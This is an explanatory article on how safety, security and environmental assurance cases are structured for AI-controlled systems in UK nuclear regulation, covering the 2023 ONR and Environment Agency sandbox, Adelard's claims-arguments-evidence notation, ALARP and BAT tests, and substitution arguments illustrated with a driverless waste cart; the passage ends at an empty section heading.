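# Safety, Security and Environmental Assurance Cases for AI-Controlled Systems: Claims, Substitution and the Time Split

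## What an assurance case is and where this structure comes from

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has certain critical properties in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Under SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains for one of the common notations, a case covers only a defined application in a defined environment, so a good case for a crane on a sheltered dock supports few conclusions about the same crane on a ship.

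In 2023 two British regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, published *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, the final report of a pilot project, which outlines an assurance case for systems that contain AI. The top claim is that a system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. The next claim substitutes for it and states that the system meets a set of requirements. This is then split into two claims about time, that the system meets the requirements at the start and that it continues to meet them. Very little of this structure is specific to AI, and the difficulties arise in supporting the claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote an earlier version at the London safety consultancy Adelard, remark that their claims about requirements look much like those for any other system,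 at least on the surface.

### Who writes the case and who judges it

In the UK nuclear industry, the case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for the risk. On a licensed site that is the licensee, and a licence condition requires it to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning. ONR's *LC 14*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, describes what those arrangements should look like. Suitably qualified staff write the documents, sometimes with contractors, and others review them. For work in the higher hazard categories, people independent of both the authors and the operators assess the case separately, and the licensee's nuclear safety committee then considers it. Managers approve the case before the activity starts.

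The licensee sorts its documents into those categories by the harm that could follow if someone had conceived or carried out the work badly, and not by the risk the authors think remains. (So a team that believes its AI will almost never fail doesn't get a lighter review on the strength of that belief.)

ONR's inspectors judge whether the result is adequate, but they are a secondary audience. *Safety cases*, ONR's 2026 guide to assessing them, calls the dutyholder the "owner and prime user" of the case, because the people running the plant must learn from it which limits to respect and why. ONR prescribes no notation and tells inspectors not to insist on one. When a submission mixes nuclear safety with security or environmental protection, ONR reminds inspectors to keep in mind the limits of their legal powers and knowledge and to consult colleagues or other regulators, so a case with a three-part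 top claim will have several judges.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive law, which spells out what the dutyholder must do, from goal-setting law, which sets what the dutyholder must achieve and leaves the method open. Most UK law on safety, security and environmental protection is goal-setting. If a prescriptive rule required a shielding wall one metre thick, an inspector could check compliance with a tape measure. If the law requires only that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP, the UK test), measuring the wall does not settle whether the site complies. The licensee chose the thickness, so the licensee has to explain why it is enough, and that explanation is the safety case.

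Whoever wrote the one-metre rule also had a reason for it, but the rule doesn't state it. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes industries where engineers follow an established process and collect test results and inspection reports, but nobody writes down why this evidence shows that the particular system is safe. The paper calls the unwritten rationale an implicit safety case. This can work for a familiar technology, but it works badly for a new one, which may not have a settled rationale yet.

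Goal-setting regulators can take a shortcut by asking whether the dutyholder followed accepted good practice. Little such practice exists yet for AI in nuclear plants, so dutyholders have to justify by argument what they could otherwise justify by precedent. ONR concluded from its 2026 project that goal-setting law can accommodate AI better than rules-based regimes, whose legislation and standards need time to mature, though ONR was judging its own framework. The drawback of this flexibility is that a licensee with a novel system has few examples to copy. ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledge this and give it as a reason for working through trial cases with industry.

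### Claims, arguments and evidence

The vocabulary of the 2023 outline comes from Adelard. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. One of the company's examples is "Unit testing is complete." An argument describes the approach that connects a claim to its support. Evidence is a reference to the supporting material, such as a hardware reliability report.

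ONR defines claims a little differently, as assertions that the case shows to be true with appropriate confidence. Adelard's usage is more useful for critiquing a case because it allows for claims that are false and claims that are true but unsupported. "Argument" can also mean either the whole chain of reasoning or one step in it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

The chain is necessary because evidence rarely bears directly on what people want to know. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test report to support or refute. People writing a case therefore break such a claim into smaller and smaller ones until they reach claims that evidence can settle.

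For example, a pump might have two known hazards, overheating and leaking. Its engineers claim that the pump is acceptably safe in normal operation. They argue this by addressing each known hazard separately, which gives two smaller claims: overheating cannot start a fire, and a leak cannot reach the operators. They cite a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that would lead to a fire) as evidence for the first claim and a pressure-test report for the second. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, has different names for the claims, argument and evidence.

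| Adelard's term | GSN term and shape | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | "The pump is acceptably safe in normal running", and the two smaller claims |
| Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) | Take each known hazard in turn |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | The fault tree and the pressure-test report |

Showing that the pump is safe from two hazards shows that it is safe overall only if there are no others. A better fault tree won't help if the engineers missed a hazard. A GSN author can record "there are no other credible hazards" as an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", or make it a third goal with its own argument and evidence. In Adelard's notation, it can be a side-claim, an extra claim giving the reason the lower claims are enough for the upper one. A side-claim can also have its own argument and evidence.

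Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and a bad pump case and a good one can have identical diagrams. SCSC states explicitly that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and leaves readers to decide whether the support is adequate.

### The sandbox of 2022–23

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a new technology together, outside any formal decision about whether to permit its use. ONR announced the results of this sandbox in November 2023, in *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*, and described it as the world's first in nuclear regulation.

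The pilot grew out of an expert panel that met in March 2022. The panel decided it would be more useful to discuss particular uses of AI than AI in general, so members brought examples to the next meeting, scored them and chose two. That November the government awarded the regulators £170,950 to run the pilot. An industry body, the Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum, paid Adelard to write mock safety, security and environment cases and help run the workshops. The resulting structure therefore began as a consultant's draft, written from the industry's side for regulators to challenge.

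ONR and the Environment Agency first planned three workshops that would work through each case in increasing detail, roughly as they do when assessing a new reactor design. Discussions with the expert panel showed that serious problems might then come to light only near the end, so the regulators switched to a sequence designed to find them early.

Each application began with a problem statement, a few sentences on what the AI would do, why that would help and what the obstacles were. Adelard then drafted the mock case, a skeleton of the claims that a real licensee would have to support. At a sprint workshop, participants challenged the problem statement, heard Adelard explain the mock case, and mapped the likely evidence, challenges and benefits on a shared board. This produced four topics for each application. Adelard then developed the case in more detail. In the deep-dive workshops, regulators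 and industry discussed each topic, asking what claims and evidence each part of the case needed and whether anything would stop the application under present regulation. The project took eight months.

One application was structural integrity, where an AI system would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. The other was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure for radioactive material in which an AI system would either supervise a human operator's control of the robot arms or control them itself. The deep-dive topics for the two applications were very different, and the regulators cautiously suggest that this favours principles over detailed rules, though two applications are limited evidence. An international project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency followed the same procedure, going from a problem statement to a mock case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project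 gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

### The published diagram

Adelard built the mock case around the AI component, meaning the trained model. It asked which properties of that component could affect the whole system, including the human operators and the surroundings, and then argued that those effects were under control. The top-level claims are about the whole system. Read from the top down, with every label, they run as follows:

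- **C1**: System S is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - *Argument: substitution*
    - **C1.1**: System S meets Requirements R.
      - *Argument: time split*
        - **CD1**: The system meets the requirements initially.
        - **CF1**: The system meets the requirements in the future.
    - **SR1** (side-claim): Satisfying the requirements implies the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
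      - *Argument: substitution*
        - **CR1**: The safety, security and environmental impact requirements are sufficiently defined for the system.
          - *Argument: decompose over areas of focus*
            - The safety requirements are sufficiently defined (no label).
            - The same claim for the security requirements (no label).
            - The same claim for the environmental impact requirements (no label).

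The labels are only reference codes. Substitution is one of Adelard's five standard kinds of argument step, and the time split is an example of another, decomposition.

C1.1 is the claim that the system meets R, and SR1 is the claim that any system meeting R is acceptable. C1 follows from the two together, but not from either alone. If SR1 is false, a licensee could prove C1.1 and still have an unacceptable system that does exactly what its specification requires. The pump example had the same problem with its missing third hazard, but here the doubtful claim, SR1, appears in the diagram with an argument beneath it.

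But only the upper substitution has a side-claim. Nothing in the diagram justifies the step from CR1 to SR1, or shows that "initially" and "in the future" together cover everything. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that they often leave out side-claims for brevity and that a real case would need to state and justify them, so anyone who uses the outline will have to fill these gaps.

How hard it is to support CF1 depends a good deal on the kind of model in the system. A frozen model keeps the same parameters in service unless a controlled update replaces it, while a continuously learning model changes its own parameters during use.

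The regulators do not cite a source for the structure, but it fairly clearly comes from a set of templates that Adelard published in 2021 for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the UK's defence laboratory. The templates contain nearly the same argument, with SR1, CD1 and CF1 in the same roles, but their top claim is about safety alone. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind an autonomous transport vehicle and a surveillance drone. They compare the structure to the three-part safety case common in UK defence, which covers the requirements, then the design, then operation in service.

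The label CR1 changed meaning when the structure moved from defence to nuclear. In 2021, CR1 was the claim that the requirements are well-defined, which is mostly about how well they are written, and there were separate claims that they are complete and valid. In 2023, CR1 became the claim that the requirements are "sufficiently defined", and because the separate claims were gone, it now has to cover completeness and validity as well.

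According to a note on Adelard's slide, later slides break each claim down further. The regulators published only that slide, so the diagram stops well above the level where evidence would appear. Readers have to infer what belongs under CD1 or CF1 from the 2021 templates and the regulators' account of the workshops.

ONR and the Environment Agency also state that the findings are "not formal regulatory positions". The findings come from two applications and from sessions designed to let regulators and companies speak freely. A licensee would get no credit for copying the diagram into a submission. ONR reused the three claims about requirements in its 2026 sandbox with a similar disclaimer, adding that a separate, independent team would assess any real application.

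## The top claim that a system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound

For a UK nuclear site, C1 contains three judgements, because "acceptably" means something different for safety, security and environmental soundness. System S is much larger than the AI model.

### Acceptably safe

Nobody can run a nuclear site at zero risk, so "safe" has to mean that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty that the industry usually calls ALARP. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide for inspectors, takes its interpretation of this duty from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The dutyholder weighs the risk that a further safety measure would remove against the sacrifice it would require in money, time or trouble. The dutyholder may leave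 the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, not merely greater than it.

The law doesn't put a number on "grossly". At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested factors of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. Suppose a force limiter for a robot arm costs £60,000 and would prevent harm worth £10,000, a ratio of six. On Locke's figures, a licensee could argue against fitting it if the harm would fall on workers, but not if it would fall on members of the public already at fairly high risk. ONR treats ALARP as mainly a matter of reasoned argument, so it would not accept the arithmetic alone in either case. It also ignores whether the company can afford the measure.

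ONR also looks at the absolute size of the risk, which it classes as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. The consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) repeats the long-standing boundaries. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both.

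People often confuse this with ALARP, but a licensee can pass either test and fail the other. The owner of an ageing plant might do everything reasonably practicable and still leave workers exposed to a risk above the 1 in 1,000 limit. The owner of a modern plant might expose people to a risk of only 1 in 10 million and still breach the duty, because a free change of procedure would have removed that risk, though ONR is unlikely to pursue such a breach. A claim that S is acceptably safe therefore needs support on both tests. ONR combined them in its 2026 sandbox report, where it expects dutyholders to manage any uncertainty from a new technology within a "demonstrably tolerable and ALARP risk envelope".

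### Acceptably sound for the environment

For radioactive discharges and waste, the test is whether the operator uses the best available techniques (BAT). The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) explains the legal basis in England and Wales. The Environment Agency must keep the public's exposure to radiation from waste disposal as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, and operators achieve this by using BAT. The UK government's *Radioactive substances management generic developed principles* add that operators should prevent emissions and waste where practicable, and otherwise reduce them.

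BAT and ALARP differ in the situations they cover and the effects they count. The permitting rules behind BAT deal with discharges and disposals in normal operation, while ALARP extends to accidents. An ALARP argument covers only the dutyholder's own business, so if a site's new cutting robot leaves awkward offcuts for a neighbouring company to handle, the site's argument does not include the neighbour's difficulty. Under BAT, wider social, economic and environmental effects can count towards compliance.

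An AI system could keep its operators very safe and still fail on BAT. Participants in the 2023 sandbox hoped that a robotic glovebox would produce less waste, partly because workers would need less protective clothing, but they also worried that it might unintentionally increase dust or waste. They asked whether the contaminated robot could be disposed of. Permitted discharge limits are not part of this balancing, so no benefit from AI would excuse exceeding one.

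How strictly to apply ALARP and BAT is in dispute. Nuclear companies told the UK government that they find it hard to know when they have produced enough evidence, and that this uncertainty leads to overcautious decisions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a UK regulatory review has also questioned how the "reasonably achievable" principle works in practice. The meaning of "acceptably" could therefore shift without a change to C1's wording.

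### Acceptably secure

An engineer can use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve sticks, but records are much less help with a saboteur, who chooses when to act and can look for the weakest point. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) therefore start from a design basis threat, a government document that describes the attackers a site must be able to resist and their capabilities. Officials review the design basis threat every year and revise it every three years.

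The dutyholder then sorts its nuclear material by how serious theft or sabotage would be, and gives stronger protection to the higher categories. ONR calls this the graded approach. Security is acceptable when the protection is adequate against the stated threat and proportionate to the consequences. ONR considers insiders, who already have authorised access, among the most serious threats. For an AI system, an insider could be an engineer with permission to edit the training data.

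A very low accident rate is not evidence that a system is secure, because the accident figures come from equipment that fails by chance and don't cover deliberate acts, such as an insider altering the training data.

### Where the benefit of using AI comes in

A licensee can't support C1 without discussing benefits, even though C1 doesn't mention them, because each test involves a comparison with other options. Under ALARP, the dutyholder has to say what more it could do, and one answer is to do the job without AI. Under BAT, showing that a technique is the best available means comparing it with others. Security plans should identify improvements that the dutyholder considered and rejected. ONR also wants designers to include only the functions that are essential to operations, so an inessential AI feature counts against a design.

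ONR and the Environment Agency concluded that dutyholders should state the benefits of AI at the outset and compare them with those of traditional techniques. The industry calls this optioneering. ONR expects it to begin with the safest option and to be more rigorous where no good practice exists.

Suppose that an AI inspection system costs less than human inspectors but is slightly more likely to miss a crack. For ALARP purposes, keeping the inspectors is a further safety measure, and their wages are its cost. To justify replacing them, the licensee would have to show that this cost is grossly disproportionate to the added safety. This would be harder if human inspection is also established good practice, because ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides.

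The same reasoning can favour AI. If a robot would spare workers a large radiation dose at modest cost, the licensee has to explain why it still sends people in.

A licensee can count profit lost during a shutdown as part of the sacrifice. But ONR believes it has no authority to consider national aims such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on", so a licensee can't offset a safety risk by pointing out that AI will help the country generate more clean electricity.

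Where failure of the AI component could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise analysts to assume that it will fail, with a probability of 1. This removes some benefits from the comparison. In the inspection application, people supported by modelling had around a 90% chance of detecting a defect. A licensee might hope to claim that AI does better, but it can't take credit for detections by a component it assumes will fail. It can still claim the benefit of keeping workers' hands out of a glovebox, provided the robot arms stop safely when the AI fails.

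### What "System S" includes

S consists of the trained model, the equipment and software around it, the people who work with it and the surroundings in which they use it. ONR and the Environment Agency focused on the whole system because the rest of it can limit the damage when the AI component fails. A robot arm that can't break its enclosure is less dangerous than one that can, even if the same model controls both.

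The sandbox participants sketched several ways of using AI in inspection. In the most cautious, the model reads inspection reports and advises a panel of experts, who decide what to do. In another, the model bypasses the panel and makes separate decisions that people can review. In the least cautious, it works from continuous monitoring and nobody reviews its decisions. The model could be identical in all of these, but C1 might be true when S is the advisory system and false when S is the unreviewed one. The published structure therefore could not support a claim that the model by itself is acceptably safe.

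Adelard's approach was nevertheless "AI-centric", in that it started from the properties of the model that could affect the whole system. For the inspection model, these might include how often it misses a crack and how much noisy data degrades its performance. The plant's fire doors would come into the argument only if the AI changed something about them. This kept the workshops focused, but the resulting argument strictly supports only the claim that adding AI does not make an otherwise acceptable system unacceptable. To support C1, a licensee also needs the ordinary case for everything else.

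The boundary of S can also cause difficulty. The sandbox's description of the inspection system suggests that cancelling some inspections might still be ALARP if the inspectors do more useful work elsewhere. If S is the inspection system, that benefit arises outside S. The argument is legitimate because ONR expects dutyholders to consider the risk of the facility as a whole, but the licensee would have to explain why a claim about S depends on work done outside it.

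### One claim or three cases

C1 joins the three properties with "and", so it is false if any of them fails. Logically, a licensee could prove it by combining three separate cases, one for each property. The best reason for a joint claim is that separate cases might not describe the same system.

Specialists could use a remote connection to monitor an AI system for erratic movements, which helps safety, and for unexpected volumes of waste, which helps environmental protection. The connection also gives an attacker a possible way in. If the safety and environmental teams assume that it is switched on and the security team assumes that it is switched off, each team can write a sound case, but no single system will match all three. A single top claim about a single S makes that mistake easier to catch. Under ONR's draft principles, dutyholders should similarly coordinate safety with security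 and environmental protection so that none compromises another.

Security failures can become safety failures. PAS 11281, the British Standards Institution's 2018 code of practice for connected vehicles, starts from this premise. An attacker who takes over a vehicle's brakes, for example, has created a safety problem. According to ONR, nuclear dutyholders would not normally consider malicious acts when deciding which preventive measures safety requires, although they should consider how to limit the consequences. Even an excellent nuclear safety case may therefore contain very little about preventing sabotage. Distinguishing malicious from accidental causes does not help during an emergency, and ONR wants responders to treat the cause as unknown until someone confirms it.

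The argument for separate cases is strong and mostly practical. Different laws govern the three properties. ONR judges safety and security, while the Environment Agency judges discharges and waste in England. Safety cases use fault analysis, environmental cases use estimates of discharges, and security cases use vulnerability assessments. When ONR assesses a new reactor design, it expects a separate security report that identifies what needs protection and categorises it for theft and sabotage.

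A safety case should be easy for the people who run the plant to read and use, but a security case may list the plant's weak points, and circulating it widely would make the plant less secure. ONR had the same problem with its own security principles, and published them with all thirteen annexes redacted.

ONR accepts either combined or separate documents, as long as together they meet its expectations and nobody takes a combined document to mean that safety law governs security. The sensible choice is probably to keep C1 as a short shared claim, with one agreed description of S, and to put a separate case for each property beneath it, with restricted access to the security case. The published diagram doesn't quite do this. It separates the three properties only in the part about whether the requirements are well enough defined, and it has a single claim that those requirements are met. An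 inspector who wanted to know whether the system was secure would have to pick out the parts relevant to security.

### Adding safeguards: the RegLab case

RegLab, an international project at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), added a fourth property, safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections that let outsiders check that no one has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear News reported in April 2026 that RegLab's mock case covered safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. The AI application monitored a power plant's data in real time for anomalies. About 30 people worked on the case in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, and regulators or their technical advisers from seven countries supported the project.

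According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants thought that explainable AI, which gives people an account of how it reached an output, was essential for justifying safety but not enough for high-stakes uses. In those uses, the plant would still need defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that one failure does not lead straight to an accident. Participants also wanted representative, well-governed training data and warned against settling for whatever data was available.

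In one of their examples, which bears directly on the word "acceptably", an operator might use AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This would bring an economic benefit but reduce the safety margin. In response, the participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers and suggested, for example, checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model.

These findings are nearly all about safety. NEA's summary includes none specific to safeguards, a modest warning that a property can appear in the top claim of a joint case and receive little attention below it. NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025) lists AI and cyber security among the topics for 2026 and 2027, so security at least should receive more attention.

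### Adding ethics: the BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, widens the top claim much further. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Like the British regulators, the York group argues about the whole system, but it places an ethical argument above the one for system safety. Its top claim is roughly that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. To support this, a developer has to show that the system does some good, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict people's choices. The developer must also justify the trade-offs among these and show that no group bears the risks without sharing in the benefits.

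One of the paper's examples is a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home. The robot has to monitor the user, who will be partly undressed, and a remote support team can monitor the robot. A designer could make the robot physically safe, secure against hackers and low in environmental impact, and still give the user far too little privacy. C1 would then be true, but many people would still call the system unacceptable.

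In the nuclear glovebox example, workers would receive lower radiation doses and the company would gain a machine that can run day and night, while people living nearby would share the risk of a leak. ONR expects dutyholders to consider every group at risk. But ALARP compares risk with the dutyholder's sacrifice, and doesn't require that the people who bear the risk benefit. Under the BIG argument, the company would have to address that imbalance openly.

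No nuclear regulator has the job of judging the ethical argument. The UK government reminds regulators to stay within their legal powers, and probably no inspector could refuse permission because a robot's benefits were unfairly shared. A licensee could still make the argument to its own board or to the public. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

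## Argument blocks and the substitution of requirements for acceptability

The published argument gets from C1.1 to C1 by substitution, one of the five standard argument steps that Adelard calls blocks. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the blocks in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* by studying the structures of real cases. They wanted a small set of reusable steps that would make arguments simpler and more uniform.

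### The five blocks

A driverless cart can illustrate all five. It carries drums of waste along a corridor between two stores, and a trained model uses camera images to steer and brake it.

| Block | What it does | In the case for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts that together cover it | The cart is safe in the first store, in the corridor and in the second store, so it is safe on its whole route. |
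| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that can stand in for it | Another cart of the same design stops in time, so this one does too. |
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a more precise meaning | "Stops in time" means stopping at least 0.5 metres short of a person. |
| Calculation | Computes or proves something from other claims | At 1 metre per second, with 0.5 seconds to react and 0.4 metres to brake, the cart needs 0.9 metres to stop. |
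| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim directly to its evidence | According to the trial log, the cart stopped in time in all 500 trials. |

Decomposition is easy to get wrong, because a whole doesn't always share the properties of its parts. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe. The cart could have an excellent camera and brakes and still hit someone if the camera reports distances in feet and the brake controller reads them as metres.

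Some properties divide neatly. In another of Rushby's examples, a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds. Its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, or 9 in total, so the claim holds if the connections between them add no more than 1 millisecond. Authors can also divide a claim by operating mode, environment or phase of the system's life, and the time split is a division by phase.

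Evidence incorporation supports only a claim about what the evidence directly shows, such as the trial log's record that the cart stopped in 500 trials. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this the measured claim and distinguishes it from the useful claim, which is what the evidence means. Here the useful claim might be that the cart stops reliably in daily service. Moving from the measured claim to the useful claim requires a substitution, in which the trials stand in for daily service. A case that separates the two claims therefore has substitutions just above its evidence as well as at the top.

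### Side-claims and deductive steps

The cart's decomposition needs a side-claim that the two stores and the corridor make up the whole route, just as the argument over the pump's hazards needs a side-claim that no hazard is missing.

A step is deductive if the upper claim must be true whenever the lower claims and the side-claim are true. It is inductive if those claims only make the upper claim more believable. "The cart stopped in all 500 trials, so it will stop next time" is inductive, because the next person might be crouching behind a drum.

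In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want argument steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". An inductive step contains a gap that nobody has described, so a reviewer may feel uneasy about it but has no particular statement to check. To make the step deductive, the case's writer has to state the missing condition as a side-claim, which people can then support or challenge with evidence. Early in a project, when the writer may not know the condition, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a reminder. Where no deductive step seems possible, they want the writer to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

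This rule is easier to satisfy than it looks. Any inductive step becomes deductive if the author adds the side-claim "if the lower claims are true, so is the upper one". For the cart, that would be "a cart that has stopped 500 times will stop next time". The logic is now perfect and the cart is no safer, because all of the doubt has moved into a side-claim that nobody should believe without more support. The benefit is only that a reviewer knows which sentence to attack. (That is still a real benefit, given how long these documents can get.)

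In 2015 Rushby described assurance cases as inductive arguments, since no case can amount to proof. The later rule doesn't really contradict this, because Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case's starting claims, and therefore its conclusion, are plausible rather than certain. They moved the uncertainty from the reasoning steps to the claims, where the people writing a case can also attach probabilities to it.

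AI makes the rule harder to follow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares traditional engineering, where designers write a specification and check the product against it, with large AI models, whose developers discover many capabilities after training. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers compare the model with whatever it replaces or use a stand-in measure such as a simulated game. Lee and colleagues conclude that this pushes the reasoning towards induction and statistics. An honest case for an AI system will probably contain more steps that are openly inductive than a case for a valve.

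### From requirements to acceptability

Let A(S) stand for "system S is acceptable" and M(S,R) for "S meets the requirements R". With an arrow for "implies", the first step of the published argument is:

- **C1.1**: M(S,R)
- **SR1**: M(S,R) → A(S)
- Therefore **C1**: A(S)

This is valid for any S and any R, so anyone who doubts C1 has to doubt C1.1 or SR1.

Descriptions of the block make it sound more demanding than this. Bloomfield and colleagues define substitution as turning a claim about an object into a claim about an "equivalent object". When they replace a claim about a property with a claim about requirements, they write of justifying the equivalence of the two claims. Strict equivalence would also need A(S) → M(S,R), meaning that an acceptable system always meets R. The argument never uses this second implication, which is often false. If R requires the cart to stop 0.5 metres short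 of a person, a cart that stops 0.45 metres short fails R but may well be acceptable.

Failing R therefore doesn't prove that the cart is unacceptable. It leaves C1 without support, and the licensee has to improve the cart or argue for a different R. (Loosening R after a failed test should make any inspector suspicious, but it isn't a logical error if SR1 still holds for the looser version.)

Treating the step from "is acceptable" to "meets R" as a substitution leaves open whether a cart that meets R is acceptable. The step resembles a concretion, because "meets R" is more precise than "is acceptable", and it is very similar to one of Rushby's examples of concretion, in which an author replaces "safe" with a claim about the probability of particular losses. But if "acceptable" simply meant "meets R", SR1 would be true by definition. A licensee cannot define the word that way, because the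 legal tests for risk and waste do not depend on what the licensee writes in R.

What the licensee gains is a claim that people can test. R for the cart might contain three requirements:

- The cart stops at least 0.5 metres short of any person in its path.
- It accepts route changes only from two named terminals.
- It carries each drum in a tray that can hold the drum's full contents.

Engineers can check the first with a dummy and a tape measure, the second by sending commands from other terminals, and the third with a drum of water. None of these checks requires them to decide what "acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound" means.

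The drawback is that every doubt about whether R is right moves into SR1. Suppose the corridor has a ramp and nobody wrote a requirement about tipping. The cart could meet all three requirements and still tip, dropping a drum on someone's foot. Running the dummy test another thousand times wouldn't reveal the problem, because those tests support C1.1 and the fault is in SR1. A requirement can also be wrong. For example, half a metre may be enough for someone standing still but too little for someone who stumbles forward. The licensee has to rule out both missing and wrong requirements in its support for CR1.

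Authors have some choice about which claim is difficult to defend. They could make SR1 much easier to defend by adding a requirement that the risk be ALARP, but C1.1 would then require the judgement they had removed from C1. They could also choose a single requirement that is trivial to test, such as a maximum weight of 300 kilograms, but SR1 would then be impossible to defend. A good R has to be specific enough to test and complete enough that meeting it settles the question of acceptability, and these aims conflict.

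The reasons given for SR1 must apply to any cart that meets R in that corridor, including a badly designed one that meets R by luck. It isn't enough for SR1 to be true of the actual cart, because in elementary logic "if P then Q" is true whenever Q is true, whatever P is. If the cart is acceptable and also yellow, then "the cart is yellow implies the cart is acceptable" is true of that cart. But nobody could know this without already knowing that the cart was acceptable, so using it to argue for acceptability would be circular. A reviewer can test SR1 by trying to imagine a cart that meets every requirement but that no sensible person would allow near the drums.

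### Simulators, second sites and new versions

The substitution at the top of the diagram changes the property from "acceptable" to "meets R" and keeps the same system. Most other substitutions change the object instead. For example, engineers show that one thing stops in time and conclude that another does too. They also need a side-claim that the two don't differ in any way that matters to stopping. Rushby notes that makers of medical devices argue like this under the US 510(k) procedure, in which they try to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to another.

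Whether two things are equivalent depends on the property being compared. Two carts that differ only in colour are equivalent for braking but perhaps not for visibility, so a side-claim that they are "equivalent" is too vague to check unless it specifies the property.

#### A simulator for the real plant

The makers of the cart might run a million simulated journeys. To draw a conclusion about the real corridor, they need the side-claim that the simulator reproduces everything in the corridor that affects stopping, including the grip of the floor, the light, faults in the camera image and how people move. If cleaners wash the corridor every evening but the simulated floor is always dry, this side-claim fails, and the simulated journeys give very little information about evenings.

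A one-way implication is enough here too. The simulator needn't match the corridor if it is harsher in every respect that matters, because a cart that can stop on simulated ice can stop on a damp floor. This works well for brakes, whose physics is fairly simple, but less well for the trained model, because engineers often can't tell which images will be hardest for it. The model might detect people reliably in dark simulated scenes but miss one in bright light next to a shiny drum.

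#### One site for another

After two good years at one site, the owner might want to use the cart at a second. The side-claim is that the sites are alike in everything that affects the cart's performance, including any features of the first site that the model learned to rely on in training. If workers wear white overalls at the first site and dark green at the second, the model may be much worse at detecting workers at the second, even if the corridors are identical.

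In their 2023 findings, ONR and the Environment Agency said that when a dutyholder transfers an AI system to a new operation or phase, it should assume that the existing training data is no longer adequate. In effect, the side-claim counts as false until the dutyholder supports it. Developers often can't list the features a model relies on, so they can't easily show that the second site has all of them, even though much of what the model learned will probably carry over.

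A new site can also undermine SR1. The three requirements might be sufficient for a level corridor but not for one with a ramp. The owner would then have to change the requirements before it was worth comparing the cart's performance at the two sites.

#### The tested version for the deployed one

Testing takes time, so the version in service may be newer than the version that passed. The side-claim is that none of the changes between the two versions affects stopping. It would be false if the supplier had retrained the model to recognise drums better and made it worse at recognising kneeling people.

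With conventional software, engineers can often trace which parts changed and retest those. Lee and colleagues argue that this tracing doesn't fully work for large neural networks. They also note that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner of such an application could be relying on a substitution without knowing it. The simplest remedy is to check that the deployed model file is identical to the tested one. If it is, the side-claim is trivially true of the model, though the camera, the brakes and the settings could still differ.

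Outdated evidence can also remain in less obvious parts of a case, such as the validation of a test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, the developers validated their oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Unless the developers know more about how the oracle works, the earlier validation provides no evidence for the changed requirements, because nobody has checked whether the oracle judges results against them correctly.

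#### Several substitutions in a row

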